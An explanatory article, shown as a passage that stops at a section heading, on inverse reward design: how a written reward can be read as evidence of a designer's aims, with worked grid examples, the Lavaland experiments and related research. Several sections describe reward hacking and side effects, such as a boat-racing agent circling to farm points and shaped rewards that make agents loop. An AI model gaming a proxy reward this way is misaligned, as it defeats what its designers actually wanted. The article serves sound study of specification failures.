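# Inverse reward design and whether designers know their own objectives

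## Writing a reward function for a machine

Inverse reward design is an artificial intelligence method that uses the reward function a designer wrote for a machine to infer what the designer wants. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error, an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. Designers often write reward functions that leave out part of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the machine should treat the score as evidence about the designer's aims. This evidence holds for the settings the designer had in mind, and the machine has reason to be careful elsewhere. The proposal assumes that people write fairly good rewards for situations they have thought about, and that they have a definite aim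 for the reward to express.

### A robot in a garden

Suppose a small robot has to cross a garden laid out in squares to reach a gate. The environment is the garden and the rules for what happens when the robot moves. A state is the situation at one moment, here the square the robot is on, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the environment and the reward together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field. A trajectory is one complete run from the starting square to the gate.

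In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses a grid of this kind with a reward of −1 for every step until the goal. The total for a trajectory is then minus the number of steps, so the quickest route has the highest total.

Suppose the designer also wants the robot to keep off the grass. The reward now depends on two features, or measured properties, of a trajectory, which are the number of steps and the number of grass squares. Each feature has a weight, say −1 per step and −2 per grass square. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and scores −8. The path round the lawn takes six steps and scores −6. Optimal behaviour has the highest expected total reward, so here the robot goes round.

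### Why the reward and the goal can differ

Most work on reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked how to choose it. They distinguished the reward function, which is built into the agent (the machine that learns and acts) and drives its learning, from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life from outside and is modelled on an animal's reproductive success. The reward design problem is to find the reward that leads to the highest average fitness for a particular agent and range of environments. In *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, a human designer takes the place of evolution. One reward evaluates the agent's behaviour, and the designer chooses another to guide it.

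The reward that best guides an agent often differs from the measure used to evaluate it. Singh, Lewis and Barto built a six-by-six grid called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was. Fitness includes no penalty for thirst, but every reward that beat the best copy of fitness had one. The size of the penalty mattered too, because rewards that made drinking too attractive left the agent too little time to eat.

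A second experiment gave a more drastic result. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed an agent among three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. Each time the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could not see the worm from a distance, and its planning method wrongly treated its observations as complete. Rewarded only for eating, the agent averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps because it predicted food where it had eaten before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward the search found put a small weight on eating and a large one on actions the agent had not taken lately. With that reward, the agent averaged 408.7 worms.

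How much a substitute reward helps depends on how limited the agent is. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied how many steps a foraging agent could plan ahead, in a grid where eight steps were always enough to find the food. With no planning, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, the designer's own objective worked as well as any substitute. In between, a better reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. They conjectured that an agent without limits would not need a substitute.

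### The designer as the limited party

In all of this work, the designer compensates for the machine's shortcomings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the reward design problem but assumed that the designer has the shortcomings instead. Their version has four parts: a true reward, written r* (or w* for its weights), by which the designer judges behaviour; an environment; a set of rewards she could write; and a model of what the agent will do with each. She writes a proxy reward, the one she expects to produce behaviour that scores well under r*. The proxy differs from the true reward because designers make mistakes.

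The environment in that list is the training environment, the one the designer had in view or tested. The machine may end up working in a different one, the deployment environment, where a mistake that was harmless in training can do harm. In the first garden, any grass penalty above 1 sends the robot round the lawn. Suppose the designer wrote −2, but she values the lawn so much that the true figure is −50. She sees nothing wrong when she watches the robot. She then moves it to a second garden, where the direct route is the same but the way round takes 24 steps. Under the proxy reward, crossing scores −8 and going round scores −24, so the robot crosses. Under the true reward, crossing scores −104 and going round scores −24. The regret, which is the true reward lost by comparison with the best possible behaviour, is therefore 80, whereas in the first garden it was zero.

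The older and newer accounts explain the gap between a designer's aims and the rewards she writes differently, which makes it harder to infer aims from rewards. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty was good engineering, but a machine that assumed it reflected its designer's wishes would wrongly infer that she cared about water. The fourth part of the problem, the model of the agent, could in principle correct for this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent, with few limits to compensate for.

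### Side effects and reward hacking

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described two common ways of writing the wrong reward. One is to leave something out, which can cause a negative side effect. In their example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. Nothing in the reward depends on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is the most effective way to move the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage the electrical socket, the wall, or anything else she did not list.

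Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a measure that stands in for the goal without achieving the goal itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, without needing to finish the race.

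Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model reward hacking as a change between environments, in which two measurements that agree in training differ in deployment. This fits some cases but not the boat race, where the lagoon was part of the training environment from the start and the proxy reward failed there. Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy produces good behaviour at least where the designer tested it, so the method can't be expected to fix the boat race.

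Both failures still occur in current work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write a reward, train on it and revise it based on the result. In one simulated task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A figure that the researchers scripted to hop along facing backwards also earned about as much of a benchmark's walking reward as the trained agents did.

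### Extra reward to speed up learning

A reward can also go wrong because the designer is trying to help the robot learn. A robot rewarded only for completing a task has nothing to learn from if, as a beginner, it never completes it. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. The tradeoff, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, is that rewards that are easy to optimise may be poorly aligned with what the designer intended.

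Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions, with the goal just past the last. Each move loses 1 point, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every earlier move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points and ends the run, but a bicycle that shuttles back and forth exceeds that total after 107 round trips and can continue indefinitely.

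In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. In their first attempts, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and the bonus for a move is the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. (If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, the bonus is γ times the new potential, minus the old one.) With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's line, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. The bonuses cancel over a round trip, so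 its total reward is still −2. They also proved that any other added reward may change which behavior is optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

This kind of safe shaping could not have fixed the worm-hunting agent. Its designers needed to permanently change what it pursued, and Singh and colleagues point out that a bonus that preserves optimal behaviour only speeds up learning and loses its influence as learning continues.

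Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. He adds that most reinforcement learning problems in practice have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in. A reader can't easily tell which terms express the designer's aim and which are hints to the learner. Even the points for hitting targets in the boat race can be read either way. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, class them as a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI described them as a score that its researchers had taken to stand for winning.

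### From a choice to a belief about wants

To use a person's choice as evidence, a machine needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. In one common rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For example, a designer might give each square of grass the robot crosses a value of −2. In the first garden she can write a reward that sends the robot round the grass, which is worth −6 to her, or one that sends it across, which is worth −8. With β = 1 the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so she writes the better reward 88 percent of the time. With β = 0 she picks at random, and with β = 3 she picks the better reward more than 99 percent of the time. Under this rule, people make a mistake less often the more value it loses them.

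Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the rule to writing rewards. The designer's options are all the proxy rewards she could have written, and the value of each is the true reward she can expect from the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer what the designer wants from the reward she wrote. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Suppose the robot initially thinks the designer's true penalty for crossing grass is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5 per square, and she writes a reward that sends it round the lawn. A designer with a penalty of 2 would do that 88 percent of the time, but one with a penalty of 0.5 would do it only 27 percent of the time, since she would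 prefer the shorter route. The posterior probability of 2 is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77 percent. If the robot is instead choosing between 2 and 50, the same calculation raises the probability of 50 only from 50 percent to 53. The first garden is therefore good evidence that she minds the grass, but it tells the robot almost nothing about how much.

Whether a machine can safely act on such inferences depends on three questions. Is a written reward evidence of what its designer wanted in the places where she tested it? Can the machine tell what that evidence doesn't settle, such as the choice between 2 and 50 in the first garden? Does the designer already have a preference about what it doesn't settle, or would she form one only when she saw the robot start across the lawn?

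## The lava grid world: a written reward read as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce inverse reward design with the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she trains a vision system to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. In use, the robot comes to lava. The vision system gives the lava a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive straight into it. Their conference abstract uses a more ordinary example, in which the designer was thinking of clean roads and the car drives too fast on snow.

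As in the first garden, Alice could not have noticed the mistake in testing, because a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour. A robot that knows where she tested can work this out and treat the value of lava as unknown.

### The model

The key assumption is that a designer is likely to write a proxy reward to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. As a formula, the probability that she writes the proxy weights w̃ is

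P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here w\* stands for the true weights, M̃ for the training environment and β for the rationality parameter. The term φ̃ lists the average feature totals, such as steps taken and grass squares crossed, when the robot pursues the written weights w̃ in M̃, and w\* · φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. The written weights affect what the robot learns only through the behaviour they produce. If grass weights of −3 and −50 both make the robot avoid the grass, it learns the same thing from either.

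Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\* · φ̃) / Z̃(w\*)

P(w\*) is the prior, or starting probability, of those weights. The normalising term Z̃(w\*) adds up exp(β w\* · φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, so that the probabilities of her writing each proxy sum to 1.

In this example, β = 1 and each step has a reward of −1. The training environment has a 2-step route over one grass square and a 4-step route without grass. The designer can weight grass at −3 or 0, and she chooses −3. With that weight, the robot avoids the grass, because the longer route totals −4 and the shorter one −5. With a weight of 0, it would cross the grass, because the shorter route would total −2.

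| True grass weight | True reward if she writes −3 | True reward if she writes 0 | Probability that she writes −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | −5 | 0.731 |
| 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.119 |

If the two possible true weights are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of −3 is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119), or 0.86. With β = 3 it would be above 0.99, because a careful designer would hardly ever send the robot on a pointless detour.

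The example assumes that the robot takes the route that scores best under the written reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the same assumption in its model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer expects a slightly unreliable robot, which picks each route with probability proportional to the exponential of that route's proxy reward. A robot with the −3 proxy would then go round only 73 percent of the time. The two proxies would differ less in their effects, and the posterior would drop to 0.74.

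A terrain missing from the training environment might have a true weight of −10, 0 or +10, each with prior probability one third. No training route crosses it, so its true weight doesn't affect how well any proxy performs in training. All three values therefore explain the designer's choice of proxy equally well. Each keeps its probability of one third in the robot's posterior, even though the robot has learned a good deal about grass.

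### Two ways round a costly sum

In many uses of Bayes' rule, the normalising term is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. Here it depends on the true weights, and in the grass example it is the only term that distinguishes the hypotheses. Going round the grass takes 4 steps, so the numerator is exp(−4) whether the true grass weight is −3 or 0. The normalising term differs because it takes into account the other rewards the designer could have written. If she didn't mind grass, a grass weight of 0 would have served her much better than the one she wrote.

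The robot can rarely compute the term exactly, because it would have to find the behaviour produced by every proxy the designer might have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies.

One approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot plans once for each sampled proxy and reuses the results for every candidate true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the best behaviour for the candidate itself to the sum. The formula they printed in 2017 leaves the exponential and β out of that added term. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, gives the corrected version:

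Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β w · φ_i)

Here φ_w holds the feature totals of the best behaviour for w, and φ_i holds the same totals for each sampled proxy. He suggests that the added term helps because a sum of exponentials is usually close to its largest term, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the best behaviour for w.

The other approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. It sums over possible trajectories ξ instead of possible proxies:

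P̂(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w · φ̃) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β

The fraction in brackets is the probability that a somewhat unreliable expert with true reward w would demonstrate behaviour with feature totals φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such demonstrations. The robot therefore works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers the person's reward from the demonstrations. The value of β is higher when the robot assumes a more skilled designer.

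In the grass example with β = 1, the approximation is exact because each of the two routes comes from only one of the two proxies. With β = 2, the exact posterior for a grass weight of −3 is 98.0 percent, and the approximation with two pretended demonstrations gives 97.4 percent. The gap can be wider in larger environments because many trajectories are not the best choice under any proxy a designer could write.

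### Choosing a route

A posterior alone doesn't determine where the robot should drive. Suppose the deployed robot can take a 2-step route over one square of the new terrain or a 6-step detour that avoids the terrain.

| True weight of the new terrain | Cross | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

If the robot maximises expected reward over the posterior, it crosses the terrain. This gives the same plan as maximising the posterior's mean reward, so the robot's uncertainty around that mean doesn't affect its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest score across the set is highest. Here, that route is the detour. If the terrain turns out to be gold, worth +10, the robot scores 14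 points less than it would have by crossing.

Averaging can still keep an agent out of the lava if it averages the probability of harm instead of the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends averaging that probability over all the explanations that fit the data. If two explanations fit equally well and only one predicts harm, a system should not arbitrarily bet on either. In the example, the chance of landing on a −10 square is one third, which a designer may well consider too high. Averaging the rewards hides that chance because the possible reward for gold offsets the possible penalty for lava.

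The worst-case robot is more cautious when it draws more candidates. One draw includes the −10 weight a third of the time, and ten draws include it 98 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell relates the method to value at risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of possible outcomes. A larger sample corresponds to a lower percentile.

The robot can take the minimum over candidate rewards for a route as a whole or separately for each step. Suppose one candidate in the sample heavily penalizes lava and another heavily penalizes quicksand, but none does both. On a route that crosses both terrains, the whole-route minimum includes only one of these penalties, while the step-by-step minimum includes both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust, probably because a limited sample seldom contains a single reward that heavily penalizes every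 hazard.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Worst-case planning compares scores from different candidate rewards, even though those scores have no common zero. Suppose the robot adds 20 to both routes' scores under the −10 hypothesis. A designer with that reward still prefers the detour by 6 points, but the scores are now 8 for crossing and 14 for the detour. Over all three hypotheses, the worst score for crossing becomes −2 and the worst for the detour stays at −6, so the robot crosses. Planning on the average score avoids this problem because the constant raises both routes' averages equally.

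This can happen in practice because the evidence from training doesn't determine the overall level of a reward. Shifting the features of every training trajectory by the same amount doesn't change the posterior. Hadfield-Menell explains that the sampled rewards may each be internally consistent but not comparable with one another. Exact inference would cancel these differences, but inference from a limited sample often doesn't.

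The remedy is to score every route against a common reference, but the choice of reference can decide the outcome. If the detour is the reference, it scores 0 and crossing scores −6, +4 or +14. Crossing's worst case is below 0, so the robot takes the detour. If crossing is the reference, the detour scores +6, −4 or −14, so the robot crosses. The robot chooses the reference option unless another option beats it under every candidate reward. The table above also has a reference, which is staying put, with no steps and a score of 0.

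Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. With the starting state as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. With the average features of the training behaviour, it falls back on what it would have done in training. The third was a measure of the reward available across all possible trajectories, so that a route is judged against what each candidate reward makes possible. The training behaviour worked best in their grid world. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually still find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation.

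### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares, and the robot can move in four directions. Under the true reward, it should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, under each of the two approximations.

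In the side-effect condition, the robot has a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The lava indicator never comes on in training, so every weight on it fits the evidence equally well.

The next condition models reward hacking with two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, but on lava one reads "target" and the other "grass". If the written reward relies on the sensor that reads "target", a robot that takes the reward literally may head for the lava. A reward that relied on the other sensor would have worked just as well in training, so the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

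Both conditions give the robot terrain labels, and in the first these include a label for lava, which the designer didn't anticipate. The two harder conditions replace the labels with 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In one of these conditions, she takes 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the raw numbers. In the other, she trains a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, and attaches her three rewards to its outputs.

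Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot. With raw numbers, the pattern was much the same as in the two easy conditions. Many formulas that fit the familiar terrains equally well give lava different rewards, and some of them penalise it heavily, so the robot stays away even though it has no concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. Inverse reward design also did worse because it had to use a reward that was linear in the raw numbers to explain behaviour that the robot had planned using the classifier's labels.

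These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether the assumptions hold for real designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the rewards in the two easy conditions at random, although the model assumes that a designer has chosen a proxy that performs well in training. They also picked their planning method by comparing options on the feature sets from those same two conditions. The measure counts only lava, so a robot that avoided every unfamiliar square would do well on it, however much time it lost or gold it missed. The conference abstract describes the method as "a step towards" preventing such failures, which fits the evidence better than the paper's claim to avoid them reliably in simple problems.

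### Reading a reward as a listener reads a sentence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how people get from the literal meaning of words to what a speaker means. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Formal models of this inference begin with an imagined listener who takes words literally. The speaker picks words that would convey her meaning to that listener, and the real listener infers her meaning from those words. In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker and a robot that takes her reward literally is the imagined listener.

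In both cases the conclusion depends on what the person could have said instead. Suppose the designer could also have weighted grass at −1, which still sends the robot across it. By writing −3, she would then have passed over two rewards, rather than one, that send the robot across the grass, and the posterior probability that the true weight is −3 would rise from 0.86 to 0.90.

In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) modelled ordinary speech as reward design. In their simulations, a guide helps a mushroom forager by giving either an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which says how much a feature such as a colour is worth. The guide's horizon is the number of patches she has in mind, including the one in view. Guides with a short horizon often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions, which worked for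 the visible patch but generalised poorly. When the horizon was above two, guides who could give descriptions gave only descriptions.

A listener who knows the horizon and infers the guide's values from her words is doing inverse reward design, and in the simulations this improved the listener's later choices. But when the guide had only the visible patch in mind and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener did worse than one who took her literally. Inferring the horizon along with the values reduced this risk and led the listener to draw more conservative conclusions.

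A robot can make the same mistake about where its designer tested. Suppose it wrongly believes that Alice tested her reward on the map with the new terrain and was content to let the robot cross. If the terrain were worth −10 to her, she would almost certainly have written a reward that sent the robot around it. If she had only those two rewards to choose from, the probability that the terrain is worth −10 falls from one third to about 0.1 percent, and the robot becomes confident that crossing is safe. Inverse reward design therefore needs a correct record of the training environment, which a literal robot does not need and practical projects may not keep.

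*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who arrange rooms and objects so that others can tell their purpose. The designer in that setting already knows the user's objective, whereas the robot in inverse reward design has to find out the objective.

### Linear rewards and missing hypotheses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. They point out that the method can't perform well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward would be close to the true one. A penalty on red that kept the robot off lava would also apply to brown dirt.

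Worst-case planning doesn't protect against this, because the robot plans only for the worst reward among its candidates. Suppose the new terrain's true weight is −100 and the detour takes 14 steps. The robot considers no weight below −10, so its worst-case score is −12 for crossing and −14 for the detour. It crosses and scores −102, a regret of 88.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the true reward isn't linear. A simulated designer answered a series of questions by choosing among linear rewards, while her true reward also depended on hundreds of combinations of features. The robot could still infer the true reward, because it learns from the behaviour each proxy produces, and so the proxies don't need to have the same form as the true reward. But when the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its posterior became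 narrow and it still had high regret in new environments, so a narrow posterior doesn't prove that the robot has inferred the true reward correctly.

Their method can't infer the weight of lava either. They note that if a feature is absent from the training environment, its weight can't be inferred from the designer's choices there.

The original method was also limited to small environments because planning took so much computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended reward posteriors to driving simulations and Atari games, including learning from raw pixels. Its neural network estimates how good each action is in the long run, and how uncertain that estimate is. The reward can be computed from these long-run values in one step, so the system doesn't have to plan again for every candidate reward. The system learns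 from demonstrations, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can treat a written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations, so designers could plausibly combine the two methods. Terrain like lava remains difficult because the posterior is trained only on states for which there is data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples from outside the demonstrations.

### Errors that follow a pattern

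Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's random mistakes assumes, among other things, that errors are independent. A designer who forgets the same thing every time violates that assumption, and the researchers left such systematic errors to future work.

Misjudging the amount of randomness is less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, for machines that learn from demonstrations, that a wrong value of β only rescales the inferred reward. Much the same is true of the formula for the proxy's probability, where β and the true weights appear only as a product. A bias in what the expert pursues does more than rescale the reward. If the expert's behaviour fits a reward that is close to the true one but slightly wrong, the machine's reward inherits that error and carries over to new environments about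 as well as the expert's own behaviour does.

### Too much caution

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that asking the designer will be the key to a better solution.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give avoiding a new patch of red flooring, in case it is lava, as an example of overly conservative behaviour. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner faces much less risk from an unfamiliar floor pattern. A car can also be too cautious, for example by never merging onto a busy highway.

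Their method maximises λ times the average score plus (1 − λ) times the average over the worst cases, which is called the conditional value at risk. The user sets the balance by choosing λ between 0 and 1. If the worst cases are the worst third of the posterior, crossing the new terrain scores −2λ − 12(1 − λ) and the detour scores −6, so the robot crosses when λ is above 0.6. The method works with any posterior over rewards, including one from inverse reward design.

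Brown and colleagues can also score the robot by how much better it does than a human demonstrator, which gives worst-case planning a natural baseline. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a robot that plans this way imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward and tries to improve on her where it is confident. This is less wasteful than avoiding everything unfamiliar, but it requires a demonstrator whose behaviour is acceptable in the new situation. Under any of these settings, the robot still doesn't know whether the terrain is lava or gold, but someone can decide in advance how much expected reward it should give up to guard against that uncertainty.

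### A proxy with no training environment

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain the origin of proxies differently and reach a much bleaker result. They assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. Their model has no training environment from which the agent could learn where to trust the proxy. The designer conveys limited information about what she wants, and a very capable agent that fully knows its environment maximises the resulting proxy as written.

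They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to keep the agent above a safety threshold V†. Under their conditions, the number of bits is at least

D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best objective that anyone could choose without knowing the designer's wishes or the environment. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the agent tries to bring about a particular outcome, it has some average chance of success across environments, and p is that average for the outcome where it is highest. When p is small, the proxy has to serve as a contingency plan that steers the agent to another safe outcome if one is out of reach. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues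 have far larger numbers in mind for a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its plan would list millions or billions of outcomes, and describing each one would take perhaps terabytes.

Inverse reward design requires much less of the designer, who, as Hadfield-Menell points out, has to get the incentives right for one decision problem instead of for every possible situation. In other situations, the robot makes up for the missing information by being cautious. Marklund and colleagues also find that restraint helps, proving that even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than an uninformed policy if designers keep the agent close enough to such a policy. They also suggest updating the objective while the agent works, which their theorem about fixed objectives doesn't cover.

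The two accounts differ most in how far they assume preferences generalise. The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend their result to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the information needed would still be prohibitive, but they leave other forms of generalisation open. Lavaland makes generalisation easy because each terrain has a fixed value, so one weight covers every grass square on every map. Real preferences probably lie between these two cases, and neither paper measures where.

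In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use what would happen if nobody deployed the agent as their reference point. They argue against using the best possible result, because falling short of it need not be harmful, and against using the worst, because that is what a malicious agent would aim for, which is not the usual worry. In Lavaland, where only the robot moves, not deploying the robot is the same as leaving it at the start. The two can differ in a world where people go on working and improving things, because a robot that stands still may be in their way.

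They also assume that a designer could specify her own preferences if she had enough time, so she is uncertain only about how to write down the true reward. Inverse reward design likewise gives the designer a fixed true reward, with a weight for terrain she has never considered. This is easy to accept for lava, since Alice would object as soon as anyone mentioned it. But if she has no settled view about some other terrain, the robot's posterior is spread over possible weights when she hasn't settled on one herself.

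## Several written rewards: one per environment, and environments chosen to expose failures

A single written reward often leaves several candidates for the true reward equally likely, because it shows what the designer wants only in the environments where she tested it. She can give the robot more evidence by writing more rewards, and the robot can help by choosing what to ask her. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general reason to vary the environment too. It proves that two sources of evidence together narrow down the true reward more than either does alone, provided each rules out possibilities the other doesn't. Within one environment, though, most kinds of evidence leave similar possibilities open.

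### One reward per environment

Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their test environments, which Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan call joint reward design. This often takes rounds of tuning, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, they proposed independent reward design, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment without considering the others.

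The robot treats every written reward as evidence about the same true reward. It assumes that she bases each one only on the true reward and the environment in front of her, so the probabilities multiply:

P(w\* | all rewards) ∝ P(w\*) × P(w̃₁ | w\*, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w\*, M̃_N)

Each factor after the prior is the observation model of inverse reward design, applied to one environment.

Suppose the direct route takes 2 steps in each of two gardens, with one step on grass. The way round takes 4 steps in garden A and 8 in garden B. The designer would accept 2 extra steps to spare the grass, but not 6. She writes a grass weight of −50 for garden A and 0 for garden B. Each weight produces the right route in its own garden, but their average, −25, would wrongly send the robot round in garden B. Independent reward design instead infers from the routes these weights produce that the grass penalty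 is worth between 2 and 6 steps.

The table shows the calculation for three possible penalties that are equally likely beforehand. It assumes that β = 1, that each step subtracts 1 point, and that in each garden the designer could have chosen one other reward, which would have produced the other route.

| True grass penalty | Probability that she sends the robot round in A | Probability that she sends it across in B | Posterior |
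|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.993 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 2% |

After garden A alone, a penalty of 10 would have been the most likely, at 47 percent.

Ratner and colleagues first tried the method with 30 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person used sliders to set the weights of different terrains in five grid worlds, once separately for each grid and once for all five together. The researchers showed them the path to aim for, so the true reward was known, and measured regret in 100 new grids. When people worked on one grid at a time, they finished sooner and their rewards led to less regret. They also rated this method easier to use, giving it an average of 5.49, against 2.35 for joint design.

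Part of this advantage could have come from the inference, since the robot took the joint reward literally. The researchers therefore also ran the inference on the joint rewards, which reduced regret, but independent design still did better. All participants had used the independent process first, so practice should have favoured the joint one.

In another study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. This time the researchers varied the order of the two processes, and the results were similar. On average across the two studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret.

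The robot in these studies planned with the average of its posterior and ignored the uncertainty around it. The gains therefore come from better estimates of the weights, and the studies didn't test whether the robot would be careful on unfamiliar terrain.

### Why a harder environment tells the robot more

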